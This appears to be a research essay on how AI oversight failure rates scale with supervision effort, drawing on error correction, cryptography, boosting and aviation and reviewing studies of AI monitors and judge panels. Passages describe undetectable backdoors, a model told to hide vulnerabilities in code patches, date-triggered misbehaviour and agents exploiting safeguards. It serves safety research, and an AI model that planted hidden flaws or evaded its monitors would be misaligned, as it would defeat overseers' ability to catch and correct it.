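Google's researchers used a simpler design, the repetition code, to look for error floors. It corrects only one of the two kinds of qubit error, so it can't run general quantum programs, but it reaches much lower error rates. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 8.4. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about 10^−10 per cycle. In 5.5 hours of operation, six bursts each disrupted around 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and larger codes of the same kind could not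 correct them.

An earlier device had a much higher floor, about 10^−6, which *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) attributed to a high-energy event such as a cosmic ray impact. Engineers then changed the junctions inside the qubits to make the qubits less sensitive to such impacts. The time the code could store a bit rose from 300 milliseconds with 51 qubits to two hours with 59, and Gidney attributes most of that increase to the redesign.

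Google's team did not know in 2024 what caused the remaining bursts. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, traced them, like the earlier ones, to radiation. The new junctions block the worst effect, but an impact still shifts the frequencies of many qubits together for about a millisecond. Gidney calls such obstacles "hurdles" and expects engineers to discover each one only when error rates stop falling as predicted. This is very close to Kevin Kelly's view that each additional nine of reliability requires a new method.

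Passing the threshold in one task doesn't mean passing it in all of them. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that errors also fall with distance on an IBM processor, but again for storing information. For operations on stored information, *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) simulated larger codes and found that current error rates are still near the crossover and that halving them would give clear suppression.

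Some steps become reliable only when most attempts are thrown away. Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026) reports that Google cut errors about 40-fold in preparing a special quantum state that some operations use up, by discarding every attempt that showed signs of an error and keeping the remaining 8%. An AI developer could do the same with drafts that take little compute to produce, but not with an agent's irreversible actions.

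The idea of a threshold carries over well to oversight. Reviewers who are right less than half the time about some kind of flaw are like parts whose error rate is above the threshold, and adding more of them to a majority vote makes the result worse. The bursts are also a good physical example of errors that share a common cause. Oversight mostly lacks an equivalent of the comparisons between neighbouring qubits, which detect an error without revealing the information the code stores. Accounts that must balance and proofs in a formal language have similar internal relations to check, but a research report has few.

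Qubits in an error-correcting code also protect one another against errors, whereas AI agents that divide up a task usually don't. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) stresses this difference. The branches that feed a gate in a noisy circuit are redundant copies, so adding branches corrects errors. If ten agents each write a different chapter, adding an eleventh agent to write another chapter doesn't correct errors in the first ten.

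### Cryptography

In cryptography, a little more work by the defender creates an enormous amount for the attacker. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so an attacker who can try B keys finds the right one with probability

B/2^k

Each bit added to an encryption key halves the probability that a single guess finds it. The widely used AES cipher scrambles a message in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computation from the user, while an attacker who tries every key has about 3 × 10^38 times as many to try.

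Two things make this possible. The first is a hardness assumption, a claim that nobody can solve a certain problem efficiently. An essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed recommends surrounding AI with barriers based on such problems, because these should resist an attacker however intelligent it is. But hardness assumptions are usually unproven, and some are less favourable to the defender than the one behind AES. The US standards agency estimates that an RSA key needs 3,072 bits to match a 128-bit AES key, and 15,360 bits to match a 256-bit one. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA. Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours.

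The other is an exact definition of a break. In a common definition, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which it is. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Real attackers often steal the key or measure a chip's power consumption instead of attacking the mathematics, and the definition doesn't cover those attacks.

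Most AI oversight lacks the exponential gap between attackers' and defenders' effort that cryptography relies on, and it lacks an exact definition of failure. For example, nobody has shown that writing a misleading safety report takes exponentially more effort than spotting one, and nobody can define "misleading" as exactly as cryptographers define a break.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, is more hopeful in the post *Exponentially harder isn't hard enough yet*. He suggests that many systems outside computer security may also require exponentially more work from attackers than from defenders. His examples are choosing good representatives in elections and not overpaying for advertised goods. On this view, people still get fooled because defenders aren't yet intelligent enough to make the work prohibitive for attackers.

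For example, suppose each unit of the defender's effort increases the effort an attack requires by 1%, compounding. A hundred units would multiply the attacker's required effort by only 2.7, but two thousand would multiply it by more than 400 million. If oversight works like this, stronger AI overseers might make deception impractical even though today's barely slow it down. Irving gives no evidence that it does, and he presents the idea as a "maybe". An attacker who gets more capable at the same rate could also cancel the advantage.

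Computational hardness can also favour the side that is hiding something. Scott Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* discusses a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on hidden backdoors in machine-learning models. For certain classes of model, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that nobody could find in a reasonable time by examining the model. Aaronson notes technical problems with the paper and adds that developers could use the same method to hide an emergency off-switch from the model itself. But an overseer looking for someone else's backdoor would be in the position of a codebreaker.

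*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question and contrasts two possible worlds. Roughly, in Adversaria, AI systems work against their developers, while in Basinland, a system that is nearly well behaved tends to become well behaved. The comparison with cryptography matters mainly in Adversaria. Errors in Basinland would be more like the noise in a quantum computer.

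Cryptography is already useful for the procedures around a judgement. A commitment can stop a model from changing its answers after it learns which ones the overseer will check, and a digital signature can reveal that an agent has altered a log, but neither helps the overseer recognise a bad answer.

### Boosting

Boosting combines many weak classifiers (rules that are right slightly more often than chance) into an accurate one. It is interesting for oversight because it can cut errors exponentially even when the checks aren't independent.

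AdaBoost, the best-known version, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, starts with a set of labelled examples that all have equal weight. In each round it trains a classifier on the weighted examples, then raises the weight of those the classifier got wrong and lowers the rest. At the end, the classifiers vote, and the more accurate ones have more say. If e is a classifier's weighted error, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each wrong example by √((1 − e)/e) and divides the weight of each right one by the same number. The total weight is then 2√(e(1 − e)) times what it was. Writing e as 1/2 − g, where g is the edge over chance, this factor becomes

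√(1 − 4g²) ≤ exp(−2g²)

The total weight starts at 1, so after T rounds it is at most exp(−2g²T). Any example that the final vote gets wrong still has at least its starting weight, because the classifiers that got it wrong outvoted the others. The share of training examples that the vote gets wrong is therefore also at most

exp(−2g²T)

The bound on boosting's training error has the same form as the bound for a majority of independent reviewers. With g = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, 346 rounds are enough to classify every training example correctly. Boosting doesn't need independent classifiers because it trains each new one with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

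However, boosting requires that for every weighting of the examples, even one that puts nearly all the weight on the few hardest, some classifier beats chance by at least g. By a standard theorem in game theory, this is the same as requiring that some weighted vote of the available classifiers gives the right answer at least 1/2 + g of the vote on every example. Boosting can only combine what the available overseers already recognise, so it could not have corrected the 51 items on which every judge in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was wrong.

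Wrong labels do more damage. Suppose ten of 1,000 labels are wrong and the first classifier is perfect. AdaBoost treats the ten wrong labels as the classifier's mistakes and reweights the examples so that those ten carry half of the total weight. Each wrong label now counts 99 times as much as a right one. The perfect classifier does no better than chance on these weights, so the next classifier must reproduce some of the wrong labels to beat chance. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that this can make a whole family of boosting methods fail. For any positive rate of random label errors, there are simple data sets on which these methods do no better than chance, although they learn the same data easily when the labels are right.

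In AI oversight, the labels usually come from people or other models. If reviewers label a subtle flaw as acceptable, boosting trains the overseers to accept it too, and the training error keeps falling as they learn this mistake. The bound also covers only the training examples, so a developer still needs a very large, reliably labeled test set to confirm a low miss rate on new errors.

It is still useful to choose each new overseer for its accuracy on errors that the previous ones missed. This requires a source of correct answers, such as planted bugs.

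### Aviation

Aviation is the best comparison for how a complicated human system gets safer over time. By the FAA's figures, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades to 2018, equivalent to halving about every four and a half years. Worldwide, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, counted 1.87 accidents per million departures of scheduled commercial flights in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024. Most of these accidents killed nobody. The increase shows how much such a low rate can vary from year to year.

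Aviation's accident rate has fallen roughly exponentially over time, but this doesn't show that it falls exponentially with effort. During those years the industry built new aircraft, changed how it trained crews and flew more, and nobody has a single measure of the effort all this took.

Redundancy accounts for part of the airline safety record. An airliner can fly after losing an engine and has several hydraulic systems. But in 1989 the fan disc of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. A fourth system with lines in the same place might have failed too. Engineers instead added a valve to keep fluid in part of one system if its lines broke.

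Such redesign usually follows an investigation. For decades, crews who were mistaken about their position flew working airliners into mountains. Another pilot reading the same instruments could easily have made the same mistake. The FAA required devices that warn crews when the ground is too close, and later ones that compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. In 1997, the US government and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and choose the most effective remedies. The FAA reports that the team's work, together with new aircraft and regulations, cut the risk of death by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

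This process is slow. An accident investigation often takes a year or more, and fitting a new device to every aircraft can take several years. It works because airlines make tens of millions of similar flights a year in aircraft that stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash still applies to later flights. But a new design can introduce faults that no earlier flight revealed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the model for 20 months.

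AI developers replace their models much more often than airlines replace aircraft. If a new model has new faults, the observation time in Bishop and Bloomfield's 1/t bound restarts from zero. But developers can learn from AI incidents faster, because they can run thousands of copies at once, keep complete records and replay incidents, as OpenAI did with its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Aviation's confidential reports of near misses similarly supply many more cases than accidents do.

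Unlike metal fatigue, people respond to inspection. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and crashed the aircraft, killing everyone on board. A capable AI agent could similarly exploit safeguards that its overseer had built against a different threat.

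Aviation's practice of investigating failures independently and then changing the design applies to AI oversight. It depends on surviving the first failures of each kind, so regulators also require an analysis before an aircraft flies.

### Five conditions

Some AI tasks come close to meeting the conditions for exponential decline. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, in which the rules determine the right move at every step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a general result for long chains of this sort. Suppose that each step has A possible answers and that the right one is more probable than any wrong one by at least γ. If m independent samples vote, the step goes wrong with probability at most

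A · exp(−mγ²/2)

With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, taking 111 samples per step keeps the chance of any error in 1,000 steps below 1%. Keeping it below 1% over a million steps takes 166 samples per step.

The table compares the four fields with AI oversight in general.

| | Independent faults | Threshold already passed | Exact definition of error | Faults that do not adapt | Trustworthy correcting mechanism |
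|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant computing | Mostly, apart from rare bursts | Yes for ordinary chips and some quantum memories | Yes | Yes | Yes, an ordinary computer interprets the checks |
| Cryptography | Not required | Yes, if the hardness assumption is true | Yes | No, but the definition covers attackers who adapt | Yes, while the key stays secret |
| Boosting | Not required, but some classifier must have an edge on every weighting | Yes, wherever that edge exists | Only if the labels are right | Yes, the training examples are fixed | Only if the labels are right |
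| Aviation | Partly, and designers have to justify it | Yes, remedies have prevented more accidents than they caused | Yes for accidents, less so for near misses | Mostly, except for sabotage | Mostly, through independent investigators |
| AI oversight | No, models share many errors | On some tasks | For formal proofs and some code, rarely for research or safety judgements | No, training can favour whatever the overseer misses | Uncertain, since it is often another AI model or a tired person |

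## What has been measured

Most experiments that vary supervision effort stop at failure rates of several percent, where an exponential decline, a power law and a decline that levels off above zero can look alike. These experiments provide better evidence about which kinds of effort reduce failures at all.

### Letting a model reason for longer

An AI monitor can put in more effort by reasoning for longer before it gives a verdict. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI varied how long a weak monitor reasoned about a stronger agent. The monitor did better with more compute, and it improved faster if it could read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. The improvement is consistent with all three curves. The difference in slope is more useful, because it means the same compute achieves more when the monitor has better evidence.

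Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the same kind of effort in models under attack. They measured effort as the compute the model spent on reasoning. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini tasks in which an adversary controlled part of the input, and counted how often the adversary got the answer it wanted. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

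On arithmetic and other tasks with one clearly right answer, the adversary's success rate tended to zero in many cases as compute grew. On requests for harmful material, it sometimes stopped falling, because the adversary found wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. Human graders often disagreed about such cases too. The paper compares the model to a judge, whom more time to think makes more reliable but who still has to apply a law with loopholes. The success rate on these requests therefore seems to have a floor, which would take better rules to lower.

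The successes don't show which curve the failure rate follows, since exponential decline and a power law both tend to zero. Seeing no successful attacks in a few hundred samples is also compatible with a success rate of 0.1%. The model that used the compute was defending itself, so the results apply to oversight only by analogy. However, a monitor that reads text written by a hostile agent has much the same problem.

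Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar robustness gains from more compute in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the models' intermediate reasoning was accessible, more compute consistently made them less robust.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helps most when the model is already fairly robust and the attacked input resembles its training data. If extra reasoning hardly helps against unfamiliar attacks, those attacks could turn an exponential decline in the failure rate into a power law, as other hard-to-catch errors can. The paper does not make this argument.

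### Adding AI judges to a panel

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* varied the number of judges by evaluating every subset of its nine models. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones on average, and using all nine raised that to only 2.18.

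The majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors on any of the four datasets tested. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning made their errors more alike. By comparison, panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent voters.

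Many developers would accept a verdict when every judge agrees and ask a person to review the item when they don't. In this experiment, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Under this rule, people would have had to review 681 items, and 29 errors would still have got through. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong but they gave different wrong answers, so a person would have reviewed them. These figures are probably worse than they would be for ordinary work, because a third of the items were ones on which the human annotators disagreed most.

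Among recent models, too, the more accurate ones tend to share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Accuracy of the majority | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 70.5% | 2.77 |
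| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 88.2% | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.41 |
| All six of these frontier models | 6 | 89% | 90.0% | 1.88 |
| The six frontier models and the five open ones | 11 | 78% | 91.5% | 3.83 |

Three independent judges who each err 8% of the time would produce a wrong majority 1.8% of the time, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was wrong 6.7% of the time. Adding the three Gemini models raised the error rate to 10%, partly because the researchers counted ties as errors. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68% of the time, while its members averaged 71%.

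The curve flattens after five judges, which is consistent with a floor, but that floor may apply only to majority voting on these tasks. The researchers did not measure how many errors remain when a single objection blocks an answer.

### People checking facts with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a study at Google DeepMind in which people and an AI model judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was factually accurate. More careful human raters had already supplied the reference labels. The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations and judged each claim. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

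Single human ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%. A majority vote of five independent raters with the same accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time, so the human raters shared errors too, or found some sentences much harder than others.

Very different curves fit these two points. At 100 ratings per sentence, an exponential through both gives an error rate of 0.1%, while a power law gives 12.7%. The error rate could level off anywhere between zero and 19.4%.

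The AI rater was more accurate overall than the human raters, at 87.7%, but less accurate than they were where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of its runs agreed, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the human raters the AI's search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3%.

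The AI rater made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 were on sentences where the AI was confident, which no person checked, so about 6.5% of the final labels would have been wrong even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly. Having people check more sentences could expose some of those errors, but people were less accurate than the AI where it was confident.

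The kind of assistance made a large difference. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions on the low-confidence sentences and looked for over-reliance, which they defined as people doing worse with help than without it when the assistant was wrong. People over-relied on the assistant when it showed its overall verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. One such version raised accuracy from 71.3% without help to 86% on sentences the assistant judged correctly, but losses on the other sentences cancelled most of the gain. Showing the verdict alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance.

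Showing people search results and quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, worked best. People were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct. When it was incorrect, they were right 64.0% of the time, slightly above the 61.5% they achieved without help.

One version was a short debate, with one AI argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against it. The debate neither caused over-reliance nor helped, and people did significantly better with the quotations. Because each side made only one argument, this does not test the repeated narrowing of a dispute that gives debate its theoretical strength. Jain and colleagues read earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In the debate games of Engels and colleagues, a stronger judge also helped, but there were too few games to measure rare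 failures.

In a later round, the more practised raters reached 82.7% accuracy with single, unaided ratings, so practice had improved accuracy more than combining five or six ratings did. The quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

### Holding violations to a target

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach and let the developer choose the failure rate. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, has an agent propose several actions, one of which is a safe fallback. Each action a has a usefulness score U(a). Weaker overseers also score the actions, and a penalty Δ(a) adds up how far each overseer's score for a is from its score for the fallback. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

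U(a) − λ · Δ(a)

where λ controls how cautious it is. After each action, the system learns whether it was a violation and updates λ by the rule

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10%, each violation raises λ by 0.9η and each safe action lowers it by 0.1η. The two balance when one action in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate converges to at most the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

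One test used 300 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches. With a target of 10%, 9.7% of the chosen patches contained a planted vulnerability, compared with 55.0% without oversight. In a text-based game with labelled ethical violations, the rate was 10.9% with the same target.

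The oversight that improved safety also lowered the share of software problems solved from 29.0% to 15.3%, not much better than the 12.0% solved by always choosing the fallback.

Another version of the software test varied the number of overseers from one to ten. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 12.2% to 9.7%, and with a target of 5% it fell from 7.1% to 4.7%. The system becomes more cautious when its overseers are weak, so these rates don't measure R(n). Better overseers should mainly allow more useful work at the same violation rate.

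Overman and Bayati warn that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophic events and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions. With a target of one violation in 100,000 actions, the update rule slowly relaxes caution over roughly 100,000 safe actions until a violation restores it. The system therefore finds the limit by occasionally exceeding it, which is acceptable for minor bugs but not for catastrophes.

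The method also depends on reviewers correctly identifying violations. If they miss half, the system will hold reported violations at 10% while the actual rate is 20%.

### Why low failure rates are hard to establish

Suppose a tester plants N errors and the overseer catches all of them. If the true miss rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)^N. To conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below r, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

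N ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

To show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses no more than one error in 100,000, a test needs about 300,000 errors, and the overseer must catch them all. If a person spends ten minutes on each error, the test takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A single miss raises the requirement to about 474,000 errors. Even an overseer that misses only one in 200,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300,000.

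The tester's reference labels also need to be more accurate than the overseer's judgments. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, 300,000 trials contain 300 wrong labels, while an overseer with a miss rate of one in 100,000 would be expected to miss only three errors. Planting errors avoids this problem because the tester knows where they are, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones an AI system makes. To identify natural errors, the tester needs a more reliable method than the overseer's, such as running the code, consulting experts or waiting to see what happens.

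The tester also cannot save effort by counting every judge's verdict as a separate trial. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges compared answers on sets of 100 items. In one category of questions, treating each set's 1,000 votes as independent made one side look significantly better in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% in an analysis by item. Ten judges checking the same 30,000 errors therefore provide much less evidence than 300,000 separate errors would.

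Telling the three curves apart takes far fewer trials than certifying a very low rate. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of errors on the first check, and a tester plants 10,000 errors and has each checked eight times. If every further check halves the number of missed errors, about 8 remain. Adding a floor of 0.1% raises that to about 18, while a power law with b = 1 leaves about 125. An experiment of this size could rule out some of the possibilities, but it could not detect a floor of 0.001%.

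Interactive proofs avoid the sampling problem because researchers can derive their failure rates mathematically, as in the experiment with handwritten digits. For ordinary oversight, researchers have to extrapolate from rates they can measure, or examine the model's internals.

### Extrapolating from many checks of each error

The curve depends on how detection chances vary between errors, so one way to predict it is to estimate that variation. Schaeffer and colleagues developed a method for doing this with repeated attempts at tasks. Applied to oversight, it would work as follows:

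1. Check each planted error many times and count the detections.
2. Choose a flexible family of distributions for the detection chance p, such as a Beta distribution stretched to fit the observed range.
3. Find the member of the family that best explains the counts.
4. Use it to calculate the residual failure rate after any number of checks.

It is hard to estimate p for an error that no check detected. After 100 checks, an error with p = 0.1% will usually look the same as one with p = 0.001%. The method therefore groups all undetected errors together and requires the fitted distribution to put the right share of errors in that group, rather than estimating p for each one.

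The usual alternative is to compute the failure rate at several numbers of attempts and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data with a known exponent, giving each method only some of the tasks and fewer attempts per task. The distributional method's relative error was about ten times smaller, which means it needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. On the full real data, the two methods gave similar exponents.

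However, the backtest used data that followed a power law. An overseer might instead have a floor, a share of errors it can never detect, and the method can reveal a floor only if it is large enough. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a tester checks 1,000 errors 100 times each. About ten errors will have no detections, ten will have one, and so on. If a further 1% of errors are impossible to detect, about 20 will have no detections, a noticeable excess. If only 0.1% are impossible to detect, about 11 will have none, but chance easily produces a difference of one. Yet after 10,000 checks, the residue would be 0.01% without that floor and 0.11% with it.

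There is little oversight data of the required kind. The 64 verdicts per solution in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* come closest, but they cannot distinguish between detection probabilities much below 1%.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* points out that a scaling law measured over many prompts may reflect differences between the prompts, whereas repeated runs of one scenario show how the model's own outputs vary. For repeated runs, the post describes Logit Path Extrapolation, a method that estimates how often a model produces a rare, undesired behaviour. The method is closely related to a technique that amplifies such behaviour to make it easier to see.

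### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

Some failures may never appear in tests, however many a developer runs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its chance of misbehaving on today's inputs may be tiny, but that chance becomes large when the date changes. Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, hopes to estimate such chances by examining how a model computes its outputs.

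Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They specified exactly how the inputs were generated, then estimated how often a model's top choice for the next word or word fragment would be a particular rare one. They compared two kinds of estimation method with ordinary sampling.

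Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, uses them more often than they would naturally occur, and gives each one less weight to correct for this. An input made 1,000 times as common counts as a thousandth each time it occurs. The other kind of method runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its internal activity. Both kinds beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

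*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It describes a method that splits the model's internal activity on each input into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder. The method then pairs each of the favouring parts with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations.

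This works well only if the two parts vary independently. The method only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, so the estimate can be biased. Assuming independence here is similar to the mistake of multiplying the miss rates of similar monitors, but within a single network.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more ambitious aim, which is to follow a model through training, record the structure it acquires, and use that structure to estimate its probability of causing a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small. The estimates must be "mechanistic", which roughly means they never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

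An example from number theory shows how sampling differs from mechanistic estimation. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have scores that add up to 40, a sampler estimates an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and unrelated between numbers. It therefore treats the 1,000 results as information about those numbers only, and estimates 40/2^30, which is practically zero. It revises its assumption only when given a structural reason to do so. For such an estimator, a million safe outputs would not by themselves be evidence that a model's other outputs are safe.

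The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a way to estimate a simple network's average output without running the network. For wide networks, this method is more accurate than sampling. But these networks have random weights, and an average output is much easier to estimate than a rare failure.

Most of the plan is still missing for trained models. The organisation has no fully understood, non-trivial example of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and it has only begun to consider inputs from real use. It also needs a mathematical definition of acceptable behaviour, which is again the problem of ground truth. A model's finished weights could in principle be too obscure for any practical analysis to reveal what the model does, so the plan relies on observing the training.

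Even a successful estimate would usually cover only how often the overseen system fails, which is one of the two factors in the rate of harmful outcomes. Developers could perhaps use the same methods to estimate how often an AI monitor approves a harmful action, but they would first need to describe precisely the harmful actions it might receive.

### What each study can show about the curve

| Study | Effort | What it can show | What it cannot show |
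|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* | Compute used by the monitor | More reasoning improves detection, especially with access to the agent's reasoning | Whether the decline is exponential or a power law |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Compute used by the model under attack | Failures can approach zero when the rules are clear, and level off when they are not | How fast they approach zero, or how a separate overseer would do |
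| Wu and colleagues | The same, in smaller open models | More effort can increase failures if the reasoning is accessible | A general curve, since the direction depends on the setting |
| *Get RICH or Die Scaling* | The same, in models with different initial robustness | The benefit of effort depends on the starting point | The failure rate at very high effort |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | One to nine AI judges | Majority voting gains little after five judges | The floor for other tasks or voting rules |
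| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Panels of 3 to 11 AI judges | Accurate judges can share most of their remaining errors | A curve, since the panels differ in quality as well as size |
| Jain and colleagues | One human rating or about 5.5 per sentence | Extra ratings help less than independence predicts, and people can correct some AI errors | The shape, since any of the three curves fits two points |
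| Overman and Bayati | One to ten AI overseers | A controller can hold violations near a target of a few percent or more | The effect of overseers on misses, or the rate of rare catastrophes |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Up to thousands of attempts per task | Unequal difficulty can produce a power law, and its exponent is predictable from less data | Whether overseers' errors follow the same distribution, or whether there is a small floor |
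| Wu and Hilton | Computation used to estimate rare outputs | Some methods beat sampling for rare outputs of small models | How failures change with supervision effort |
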